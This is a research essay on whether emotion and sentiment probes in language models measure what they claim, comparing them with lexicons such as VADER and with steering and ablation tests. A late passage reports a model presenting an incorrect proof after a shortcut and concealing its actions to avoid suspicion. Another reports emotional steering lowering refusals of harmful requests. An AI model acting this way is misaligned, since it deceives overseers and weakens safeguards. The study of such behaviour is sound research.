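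Keeman wrote all the scenes in both collections alone, and no independent panel of readers confirmed that they convey the intended emotions. A stylistic habit, such as using shorter sentences at tense moments, could help a probe tell the two kinds of scene apart. The matched scenes also differ in their events, so a probe that separates an emptied account from a growing one may respond to financial loss, to the father's anger or to words such as "withdrawal". Matching makes many other explanations unlikely, but removing a scene's emotion requires changing at least some of its events.

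### Results that word counts cannot explain

Better evidence comes from cases where the model's activations change while the words, or at least those in the lexicon, stay the same.

Tigges and colleagues found that models store sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own. They gave the open model Pythia-2.8b stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ends with "John feels very" or "Mark feels very", and the right next word is "excited" for John and "nervous" for Mark. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a story in which the characters' tastes were reversed, and measured how much the model's preference for the right word shrank. They kept the model's attention fixed so it would keep drawing on the same tokens.

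| Activations replaced | Change in the preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| Words before the comma and the comma itself | -75% |
| Words before the comma only | -38% |
| Comma only | -37% |

So the comma after "John loves parties" mattered as much as the words before it. In another version, each preference ended with a full stop, followed by varying amounts of irrelevant text about hats and bicycles. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 tokens of it. In real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered the model's accuracy by 38 points, and removing it from the commas alone lowered it by 18.

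A lexicon gives a comma a score of 0, so a probe that correctly reads the sentiment stored at a comma will seem wrong in a token-by-token comparison with VADER. Adding up the scores over the whole text avoids that problem, but it doesn't explain the model's answers in the party stories. Each story contains one "loves" and one "hates", so the total is the same whether the question is about John or Mark. The stored sentiment could still be fairly simple. The model may just copy the sentiment of "loves" to the next comma, which requires keeping track of where a word belongs but little understanding of the situation.

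The Tylenol messages, in which only the dose changes, are harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear systematic difference in the early layers at the digit where the messages diverge, and the later difference in the "terrified" probe peaked at the token just before the assistant's reply. No word in the message marks the dose as dangerous, so the model presumably combines the number with information it has learned about the drug. A probe that responded to any large number could pass a test that used only this message, so the test also needs messages in which a larger number is good news.

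Negation shows a similar pattern. In the early layers, activation at the emotion word is about the same whether a user mentions feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, it has dropped almost to zero when the user negates the emotion but remains strong otherwise. In GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues saw the change of sign in 78% to 100% of 27 negated words like "fail", depending on how they had found the sentiment direction.

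Sensitivity to negation distinguishes a probe from word ratings such as those in NRC-VAD, which are the same for "happy" and "not happy", but not from VADER, which has a rule for "not". However, VADER gives "not good" a negative score, while in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the negated emotion mostly disappears. "Not happy" can mean anything from indifferent to miserable, so a reading near zero from a happiness probe may be correct even where VADER's score is clearly negative.

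### How word scores can influence the choice of layer

These results suggest that choosing a layer by agreement with word scores may favour early layers, before the model has processed much of the context. None of the papers tests this directly, but several findings support it. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers appear to encode the emotional valence of words regardless of context. Sun and colleagues' valence direction matched NRC-VAD best in layer 6 of 32. Tigges and colleagues tested whether their sentiment directions changed the model's classification of real film reviews, and generally found the best results near the middle of the model.

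In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the first. But the probe's selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because word identities are easier to read there. Word identity helps a probe predict parts of speech, and it is all a probe needs to reproduce a lexicon's word scores.

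The preference for early layers isn't universal. In Apertus 8B, emotion vectors built from stories matched human valence ratings well only from about layer 21. The preference probably also depends on whether the probe is compared with single-word ratings or with VADER's scores for whole sentences, which reflect some context and may agree best with a later layer. A researcher can avoid the problem by using texts where the right answer depends on context to choose the layer, then testing the probe on other texts.

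### Using a lexicon as a baseline

A lexicon is more useful as a baseline for a probe than as ground truth. A researcher can collect labels from people who have read the texts and score both the probe and the lexicon against them. If the probe doesn't beat the lexicon, its accuracy gives no reason to think that it detects more than words.

Ordinary texts are a weak test of whether a probe detects meaning or words, because the two usually agree. Suppose they conflict in 50 of 1,000 texts. A probe that relies only on the words, and is right about the other 950 texts, scores 95%, while a perfect probe scores 100%. On the 50 conflicting texts alone, the first probe scores 0% and the second scores 100%, so even a small test set of such texts shows the difference clearly.

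Finding conflicting texts by selecting those on which the lexicon disagrees with the human label causes two problems. The lexicon gets 0% on these texts by construction, so even a probe that guesses at random will beat it. The selection also has a higher share of wrong human labels than the full dataset. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and people mislabel 3% of texts and the lexicon 20%, independently of each other. The lexicon and the human label then disagree on 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 21.8% of texts. The human label is wrong in 2.4 / 21.8 = 11% of these disagreements, so a perfect probe would score only 89% on them.

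It is better to write the conflicting texts, or to have readers pick them without seeing the lexicon's scores. A trained word-count classifier is a stricter baseline than a fixed lexicon because it can learn any word that correlates with a label in the training texts. Researchers should report both, since the lexicon shows how well common sentiment words predict the labels, and the classifier shows how well any words can.

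Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Structured but Silent*, though not for sentiment. Separate probes used a model's activations to detect whether answering a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether the request would change something, as a booking does. They trained the probes on 1,600 ordinary requests and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. In one of these, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to check live stock, but the answer is in the request.

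The probes were compared with three classifiers that were trained on the same requests but used only the text as input. The first used counts of words and word pairs, the second added short character sequences, and the third used sentence embeddings. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the request requires | Probe, ordinary requests | Probe, misleading requests | Text classifiers, misleading requests |
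|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 97.3% | 72.7% | 55.8% to 64.9% |
| Processing | 97.3% | 67.1% | 44.3% to 55.7% |
| A change | 99.2% | 97.3% | 75.3% to 79.5% |
| All misleading requests | not applicable | 79.09% | 61.82% to 62.27% |

The probes' lead of about 17 points is evidence that they detect more than the text classifiers can learn from the wording. The lead would have looked smaller on ordinary requests alone, where the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of requests and the text classifiers for 83.3% to 86.0%. On the misleading requests, the probes got all three right for 60.5% and the text classifiers for 35.9% to 38.6%.

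The overall figure of 79.09% somewhat overstates the probes' performance. Choo and colleagues labelled a request as making a change according to its explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user plans to book one. A probe can therefore do well on the question of whether a request makes a change by recognising verbs. When that question is excluded, the probes' accuracy on the misleading requests is 70%, compared with 53% to 56% for the text classifiers. The probes' accuracy was still 25 to 30 points lower than on ordinary requests, so misleading words affect them too.

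GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 independently labelled them and checked them for ambiguity. Such screening tends to keep requests that language models interpret correctly, which may favour a probe that reads a language model's activations.

The same design would work for a sentiment probe. A researcher could train the probe and a word-count classifier on ordinary reviews, then test both without retraining on sarcasm, negation outside VADER's three-word window, and scenes like the one with the urn. If the probe's score fell from 97% to 70% while the word-count classifier's fell to 55%, the probe would probably be responding partly to meaning and partly to words, which agreement with VADER on the ordinary reviews could not have shown.

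## Whether the lexicon and the model share a concept

Even an error-free lexicon would be a poor reference for a probe that measured a different concept. Checking whether the two measure the same concept is hard because "sentiment" can mean several things that usually occur together.

### Five meanings of sentiment

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My ex is having a great time on the boat that we bought together."

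| Concept | In this example |
|---|---|
| Tone of the words | Positive, because of "great" |
| The writer's attitude | Resentful |
| The character's feeling | Happy |
| The reader's reaction | Pity from a friend, perhaps amusement from a stranger |
| Tone of the text the model is about to write | Sympathetic |

VADER scores the sentence at 0.625 because of the word "great". That happens to fit the ex's mood, but "My ex is at the office while I have a great time on our boat" gets the same score, even though the writer is the happy one there. VADER approximates the tone people assign to words in isolation. In a tweet like "I love this song", the tone of the words is also the writer's attitude, which helps explain why VADER does well on tweets.

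The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) advises developers to decide first whose sentiment they want to measure, and whether they mean an attitude to a product or an emotional state. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates what writers feel from what they express, and cites evidence that readers are poor at working out what a writer felt. In WRIME, a collection of Japanese social media posts, the writer and three readers labelled each post. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) found that writers' and readers' labels differed most for anger.

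Readers can agree on the feeling in a text without having identified what the writer felt. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) reports that earlier work found annotators agree more when they label from the reader's perspective. Lexicons have the same limitation because their scores usually come from readers. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) points out that applying these scores to writers assumes that writers and readers feel the same.

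### Measuring something without a correct answer

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of traits such as anxiety. They call such a trait a construct, an attribute that a test may reflect but that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that researchers need such evidence whenever no available standard is fully valid.

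"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical check of whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are "compulsively rigid", using a psychiatrist's rating as the standard. The psychiatrist calls one patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so agreement between the test and the psychiatrist would show only that they have something in common. Likewise, agreement between a probe and VADER shows only that they have something in common, which could be sentiment, particular words or text length.

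Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to test many different predictions. In another of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale support the anxiety interpretation. Negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against ambition.

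A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl say an intelligence test item would be suspect if it correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because intelligence and age are different things. By the same reasoning, near-perfect agreement with VADER on varied texts would count against a probe meant to detect a character's feeling.

An imperfect standard such as VADER can still be useful at the start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They later trusted thermometers over their own skin because the readings were more consistent, with samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Similarly, researchers could come to trust a probe over VADER if the probe better predicted other things, such as what readers say about a character or the tone of the model's next reply.

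### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished convergent evidence, which is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same attribute, from discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other attributes.

Both are necessary because every score depends partly on the method that produced it. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have been rating mostly how much they liked each child.

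Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has one probe for the writer's attitude and another for the character's feeling, and readers rate both in the same texts. The correlations might be:

| | Readers on the writer's attitude | Readers on the character's feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the writer's attitude | 0.60 | 0.57 |
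| Probe for the character's feeling | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The 0.60 is weak support for the writer probe because that probe matches the ratings of the character almost as well. If the readers' two sets of ratings correlate at only 0.30 but the two probes correlate at 0.90, the probes barely separate two concepts that readers distinguish, and both probably measure how positive the text is in general.

Using VADER as the reference would hide this problem, because VADER gives each text one score and the two columns would be identical. Agreement with VADER is one piece of convergent evidence, and it is weak if the probe responds to the same words VADER scores. A second lexicon adds little, because lexicons share many words and often borrow from one another, as VADER did from three older lists.

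In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to machine learning and warned that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". One of their examples is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It counts an arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same. This agreement would hide the fact that police arrest some innocent people and miss some crimes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other models' output.

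### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, collected discriminant evidence for sentiment probes. In one experiment, the probes had to detect a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, with the opinion of the food as a distractor. Klein trained them on reviews in which the two opinions matched 90% of the time.

AUROC alone cannot show whether such a probe also responds to the food. Suppose good service or food counts as 1, bad service or food counts as 0, and a probe's score is the service value plus half the food value. Every review with good service scores at least 1, and every review with bad service scores at most 0.5. The probe therefore ranks the reviews correctly by service and has an AUROC of 1, even though its score changes whenever the food opinion does.

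To detect this, Klein used pairs of reviews in which people had changed only the opinion of the food. He compared probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the food opinion moved these probes' "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. In Gemma-2-9B, the range was 25% to 63%. Probes with nearly the best AUROC also responded strongly when the service opinion changed, so this convergent evidence could not distinguish the more selective probes from the others.

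The correlation between food and service opinions in the training texts caused much of the problem. When the two were uncorrelated, the shift in Qwen fell to between 2% and 28%. Even with correlated training texts, Klein could pick a somewhat better probe by testing on reviews where the two opinions conflict. This reduced the average shift in Qwen from 69% to 54% and lowered AUROC by only about 0.012. Two language models screened the edited reviews and accepted only 41% of the pairs, so the exact percentages may depend on which edits they kept.

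VADER could not have revealed the flaw in these probes. It scores "The food here is great, but the service is horrible" at -0.494, and gives the same score if "food" and "service" are swapped. A probe that correctly distinguished the two sentences would disagree with VADER on at least one of them.

### Emotions that change within a conversation

Matching is even harder in conversations. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly track the emotion relevant at the current point in the text, rather than a lasting mood of the user or the assistant.

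Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages whose tone differed from that of a sensible reply, so that they could separate the user's emotion from the reply's. In one, a user who hasn't slept for 24 hours plans to drive through the night to save on a hotel. The researchers recorded the probes' values at the punctuation that ends the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" vector was considerably stronger at the colon in all eight cases.

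They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The values at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average values over the reply, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message. The colon apparently carries information about the emotion of the text the model is about to write.

The 0.11 correlation is not typical of conversations in general, because Sofroniew and colleagues chose messages for which the two emotions should differ. The three correlations are also barely consistent with each other. If all of them came from the same data, 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to about 0.59, and it could only be that high if the reply's values were an almost exact combination of the other two. The correlations may come from different selections of probes.

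Another experiment used dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. It made little difference whether the current speaker was the human or the assistant. The user's anger therefore corresponds to one direction while the user is speaking and another during the assistant's reply.

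One score for a whole conversation cannot validate a probe of this kind. Suppose an upset user gets a warm reply of the same length as their message, and a probe correctly reads -0.8 during the message and +0.6 during the reply, for an average of -0.1. A faulty probe that swaps the two readings has the same average. If it does this in every such conversation, the two probes' averages will match whole-conversation scores equally well, whether the scores come from VADER or from careful readers.

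A researcher therefore needs a separate label for each message and has to decide which label applies at each position. VADER could still help with a rough check. If the value at the colon reflects the coming reply, it should match VADER's score for the reply better than VADER's score for the user's message. Polite openings such as "Great question" would have to be removed first.

Good agreement with detailed labels may not be enough either. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to read a speaker's lasting emotion, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On dialogues held out from training, the probe was right 76% of the time when the speaker hid the emotion and 39% when the speaker discussed a neutral topic without expressing it, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages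 had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they did not claim that it read a lasting emotion.

### Probes built from human categories

All of these probes start from concepts that people chose, and Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that they miss whatever lies outside those concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues' method finds the parts of an activation that correspond to 171 human emotion words, so its probes cannot detect anything the model might represent at right angles to all 171 directions.

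Suppose an activation had just two numbers, one for valence and one for whether the model is being monitored. A valence probe would use only the first. It could agree completely with a perfect sentiment lexicon and still not measure whether the model is being monitored, even if that mattered most in the situation.

Peiris suggests that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left, and that emotion probes respond because people describe those situations in emotional language. As evidence, Peiris cites an episode from Anthropic's published report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tried to prove an unprovable statement. The "desperate" vector rose during the real attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Because the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied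 about, Peiris argues that the vectors were tracking whether it had a way forward.

This episode fits both interpretations, because people also feel relieved when they find a way out, and satisfied with answers that are wrong. The interpretations also overlap, since having few options under pressure is much of what "desperate" means. Peiris proposes a test that could separate them, using episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, for example by widening a confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder results for these episodes but no emotion probe results. If the emotion probes stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, the emotion directions would be missing something important.

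A probe can be a valid test for a human concept even if it doesn't capture everything the model represents. For example, researchers can test whether activations distinguish happy messages from sad ones even if the model also uses categories that have no human name.

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that human emotion categories are more than an artefact of one dataset. They built emotion directions from several sources, including tweets, dialogues and descriptions of events. In the later layers, directions from one source could replace those from another with little loss of accuracy. But probe accuracy depended on the prompt. For tweets in Llama-3.1-8B, probes for six emotions reached at most 57% accuracy when the prompt had no instruction, and 81% when it asked the model to identify the emotion.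 This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that the model represents an emotion most clearly where the emotion is relevant to what comes next. The wording of the instruction also matters, since a longer version brought accuracy back down to at most 58%.

Human labels defined all of these datasets, so finding directions that transfer between them doesn't answer Peiris's point about what lies outside the labels. The objection is strongest against treating low readings on emotion probes as a sign that nothing is wrong, and much weaker against the modest claim that a probe can distinguish happy messages from sad ones. Whether an emotion direction also drives behaviour is a separate question.

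### Three explanations for a disagreement

When a probe and a lexicon disagree, the lexicon may be wrong, the probe may be wrong, or the two may measure different concepts. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that if two psychological tests of one construct correlate less than expected, the correlation alone cannot show whether either test or the construct itself is at fault.

A probe meant to measure the writer's attitude may score a text as negative while VADER scores it as positive. It can then help to ask readers who have seen neither score how positive the words sound and, separately, what attitude the writer has.

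| Readers on the tone of the words | Readers on the writer's attitude | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The concepts differ, and both scores are right |
| Negative | Negative | VADER is wrong |
| Positive | Positive | The probe is wrong |
| Negative | Positive | Both are wrong |

The sentence about the ex on the boat probably belongs in the first row. "The bakery has closed for good" belongs in the second if its writer is sorry, since few readers would call those words positive. Readers often misjudge what writers feel, so it is better to ask the writers about their attitude where possible.

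Researchers can also check the probe by editing the text. If "My ex" becomes "My daughter", the writer's attitude should change from resentful to pleased, while VADER's score stays at 0.625. The score from a probe for the writer's attitude should become positive. If it stays negative, the probe was probably responding to something else in the sentence. Edits that don't change the writer's attitude, such as replacing "boat" with "yacht", should hardly change the probe's score.

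Researchers should state which concept a probe is meant to measure before they look at where it disagrees with the lexicon. Otherwise they can excuse any failure by deciding that the probe measured something different. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that confirmation bias can make people too confident that a probe has captured its target. Cronbach and Meehl wrote of the test developer who always blames the theory that "this way lies delusion", and they required new data to support any revised interpretation. If a probe built to read the writer's attitude matches the character's feeling better, the researcher has a new hypothesis to test on new texts.

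## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can be right about every text and still read information that the model never uses, in which case the use assumption fails.

Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and the later layers respond only to the second. A probe that reads the first number is always right, but setting that number to zero would not change the model's answers. Unused information like this can easily persist in a real model, because whatever an earlier layer adds to the activation stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Training does little to make later layers cancel information that does no harm.

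### Testing use by changing activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by steering along it or by ablation, which removes the direction from the activations. The remaining layers then run as usual. If *v* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and α is the strength of the push, then

steering: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*

ablation: *h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

In the earlier toy example, "The soup was wonderful" had the activation (2.5, 4, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (2, 0, −2). Ablation changes the activation to (1.5, 4, 1.5), which lowers the probe's score from 4 to 0 and leaves the middle number unchanged. But a score of 0 may not be neutral. The cut-off in that example was 2, so the probe would now classify the sentence as negative. Setting the score to its average over many texts would avoid this bias.

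If steering along the probe's direction changes the output, that direction can influence the model. The model may still not use it on ordinary text, because strong steering can create activations that no ordinary text produces. Ablation tests this more directly, but it can mislead in two ways. Accuracy may fall only because any large change to the activations disrupts the model, or it may stay the same because the model has stored the same information elsewhere. In Tigges and colleagues' party stories, the comma after "John loves parties" mattered as much as the words before it, so an ablation limited to those words would have missed about half of the effect.

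### Removing emotion directions from two models

Khan and colleagues applied probing, steering and ablation to two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used comments that people had labelled with one of eight emotions, four pleasant and four unpleasant. They computed a direction for each emotion by taking the average activation for its comments and subtracting the average for the other seven emotions. They chose one layer per model based on how well the directions recognised emotions, without using sentiment labels.

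A logistic regression predicted positive or negative sentiment from a text's positions along the eight directions. On tweets, it was right 88.66% of the time in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Probes on random directions reached 53% and 54%, and probes on the full activations reached 91.70% and 93.46%. On sentences from film reviews, the emotion-based probes reached 81.88% and 79.13%, about 7 and 12 points below probes on the full activations.

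To test whether the models use the emotion directions, Khan and colleagues asked both models to label tweets as positive or negative. Removing these directions from the activations of the tweet's tokens lowered accuracy from about 87% to 78% in both models, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. But this comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect for the emotion directions, because activations extend much further along them than along random ones. Measured by squared length, removing the emotion directions changed the activations 6 times as much as removing random ones in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger one.

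They therefore ran a matched test. For each text, they removed only enough of the emotion component to match the change from a random removal. They repeated this with 50 sets of random directions, on 600 tweets and 600 film-review sentences.

| Texts and model | Unchanged model | Random directions removed | Emotion directions partly removed | Extra loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
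| Tweets, 0.5B | 87.17% | 86.39% | 84.00% | 2.39 (1.21 to 3.67) |
| Tweets, 3B | 87.50% | 87.04% | 85.94% | 1.10 (0.22 to 2.05) |
| Film reviews, 0.5B | 90.00% | 89.81% | 89.15% | 0.66 (−0.10 to 1.49) |
| Film reviews, 3B | 81.67% | 81.70% | 81.14% | 0.57 (0.12 to 1.09) |

The extra loss on tweets is about 14 of the 600 in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one. These losses are small partly because the matched test removed only part of the emotion component. The squared change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the test removed roughly 40% of the component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. The matched test measures how sensitive the answers are to a change of a given size, while the drop to 78% better indicates how the models do without the directions altogether.

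The statistical support is also uneven. After correction for eight comparisons, the tweet results remained significant in both models (*p* = 0.0021 and 0.042), but none of the film-review results did. When the correction was made by widening the confidence intervals instead, the larger model's interval for the tweets included zero. Khan and colleagues call all of these tests exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets in earlier work.

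They also say that the results don't establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". The emotion directions cover 57% to 59% of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, while random ones cover about 1% or less. Other directions that overlap with sentiment as much might do as much damage. This is a serious objection to the claim that the models use emotions to judge sentiment, but it matters less for a sentiment probe, which is supposed to overlap with sentiment. For a sentiment probe, the main weaknesses in the evidence are that both models belong to one family and that random directions are an easy control. Directions that separate texts by topic, for example, would be a harder control.

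Accurate probes did not guarantee effective steering. Khan and colleagues built a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four unpleasant emotion directions from the average of the four pleasant ones. On tweets, steering along this direction changed the model's preference for answering "positive" less than the most effective of 50 random directions. The reason may be that more than 99% of the variation in neutral text lay along a single direction, which also contaminated the emotion directions. A logistic regression can cancel this shared component by weighting the eight emotion scores against each other, which a fixed steering direction can't do. After they removed the shared component, steering by the same amount had about four times the effect, well above that of every random direction, although the probes became slightly less accurate.

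Another of their experiments suggests that the smaller model does not use all the available information. The model classified 85.88% of tweets correctly, while a classifier that combined its preference for "positive" with the eight emotion scores reached 92.14%. But when Khan and colleagues applied this classifier to Amazon reviews without retraining, it was only 0.52 points more accurate than the model's own answers. Much of the gain on tweets may therefore have come from learning how people had labelled that dataset.

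### Scoring steered text with a lexicon

In these tests, the model had to choose between two labels, so the researchers could count right answers. When a steered model writes freely, researchers need a way to judge whether the text has changed as intended, and several studies have used a lexicon.

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, steered a 7-billion-parameter model with directions built from restaurant reviews. They scored its answers to 49 open questions with VADER, then ten years old, which they described as "a state-of-the-art model". The scores shifted as intended, more reliably for positive steering than for negative. They caution that their automatic scorers are imperfect and that the results "only show a general tendency".

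One of their examples shows what VADER can miss. Asked to describe an ordinary family's day in 1980 while steered towards a positive style, the model wrote mostly about food and used "great" four times, for the food, the conversations, the lunch and the dinner. These four words alone give a VADER score of 0.95. The answer is positive, but the score doesn't show that the steering also pulled it towards restaurant reviews. In another example, the researchers steered too strongly towards sadness, and the model kept repeating "sadly" in its description of an elderly woman. A scorer that counts sad words would rate this steering as very successful.

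Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*, steered Llama 3.1-8B towards emotional support in text-message dialogues and counted words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon in its replies. The average score rose from 0.125 to 0.135 for joy words and from 0.230 to 0.249 for positive words, both statistically significant increases of about 8%. A trained sentiment classifier also labelled more replies as positive. This is decent evidence of a small change in wording, but a reply can contain more joy words without being more supportive.

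Sun and colleagues, whose valence direction also correlated with human word ratings, steered Llama 3.1-8B on 130 neutrally worded prompts. They scored the outputs with both VADER and a neural network trained to predict valence and arousal. Steering at full strength along the valence direction raised the network's valence score by 0.75 on a five-point scale, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 0.73. VADER's scores closely tracked the network's. Steering along the arousal direction hardly affected VADER's scores. Since VADER is meant to measure only positive and negative tone, this suggests that the two directions have different effects.

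Results at moderate steering strength are more trustworthy than the largest changes, which came at full strength. In a separate experiment on refusals, steering towards negative valence at full strength produced abnormal text in 84% to 94% of outputs, compared with less than 2% at under half that strength. Sun and colleagues say that human evaluation would provide stronger validation.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered models that accept text, sound and images, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They measured the result with a trained emotion classifier and used VADER only as a cross-check, alongside scores from GPT-5.5. The table shows the effect of steering towards joy at different layers.

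| Layers steered | Change in the classifier's joy probability | Change in VADER score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.201 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | +0.143 |
| 27 only | +0.021 | 0.000 |

The classifier and VADER rank the three settings in the same order but give different effect sizes. Steering layer 18 alone achieves 28% of the four-layer effect when scored by the classifier and 71% when scored by VADER. Scores from a trained classifier can also be unreliable. For anger, the increase was 0.166 on 30 prompts when scored by the classifier, but only 0.024 on 150 prompts when scored by GPT-5.5. The classifier's and GPT-5.5's ratings of individual texts correlated at only 0.19 for anger, compared with 0.81 for joy.

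### When only the vocabulary changes

Scoring steered text with a lexicon is risky because steering can directly change the probabilities of particular words. The raw score of a possible next token is roughly *h* · *u*, where *h* is the last activation and *u* is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Adding α*v* to the last activation changes that score by α(*v* · *u*). Suppose *v* · *u* is 0.5 for "wonderful" and −0.5 for "awful". With α = 2, the gap between their scores grows by 2, which multiplies the odds of "wonderful" relative to "awful" by e² ≈ 7.4.

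Sun and colleagues propose that this effect, which they call lexical mediation, explains part of why emotional steering changes whether a model refuses a request. Llama tends to open its refusals the same way: 77.1% contain "I can't", and none of its compliant answers do. Words typical of refusals lie towards unpleasant and calm in the model's vocabulary, while words typical of compliance, such as "Here", lie further towards pleasant. Steering towards higher arousal lowered the share of harmful requests for which a refusal word was the most likely first token from 91% to 68%, and the refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 59.5%.

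Sun and colleagues also froze the raw scores of 21 such words at their values for the first token of the reply. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. These words clearly matter for refusal, but the evidence that steering works through them is weaker. Moderate steering towards lower arousal raised refusals from 86.5% to 90% without freezing and from 26% to 44% with it, so freezing did not remove the effect of steering. However, the frozen scores may already have included some of that effect. Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

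They tested this account on refusal, not on tone, but it is reasonable to infer that a word-counting scorer may rate steering as successful when only the vocabulary has changed. The risk is greatest when the direction comes from a word list, as Liu and colleagues' valence direction does. Adding such a direction to the last activation would, almost by definition, make most of the pleasant words on that list more likely, and the text would score as more positive on a lexicon that includes them.

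As an invented example, suppose a researcher steers a model towards positive sentiment and asks what happens when a house loses its heating in winter. The model might answer:

> Great house. The great pipes are good and the great water is good good.

VADER gives this a score of 0.968. A check for fluency would catch it, but the next answer would pass that check:

A hard frost gets into many pipes, and by morning there is a lot of water on the floor.

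This answer scores 0.902. The model uses "great" and "good" in an unpleasant description without making it any more cheerful. To catch this, a person or a language model has to read the answer in context and rate its tone.

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of check. Under joy steering, GPT-5.5's ratings of fluency hardly changed and its ratings of joy rose by 0.246, whereas the joy ratings fell slightly under steering in random directions. So joy steering did more than insert joyful words into broken sentences. But it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability, from 5.62 to 8.39.

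A contextual judge still rates only the text. To show that a direction affects what the model does, researchers need an outcome that pleasant words alone can't produce. Sun and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions about politics after a user had stated an opinion. Without steering, the model sided with the user 78% of the time. Steering arousal down lowered that rate to 61%, and steering arousal up raised it to 84%, while random directions had almost no effect. Because the model chose from listed answers, the shift is unlikely to be an artefact of counting cheerful words.

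### Reading and steering can favour different layers and directions

Evidence from 2026 suggests that researchers need to test probing and steering separately, because the probe that reads a concept best may not be the best direction for steering. Wang and colleagues compared the layer where a probe detected emotions best with the layer where steering worked best. They numbered layers from 0, so layer 27 is the last one in Qwen2.5-Omni.

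| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, the name of the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. Wang and colleagues suggest that by layer 27 the next word is largely settled, so steering at that layer comes too late, even though the emotion is easy to read there.

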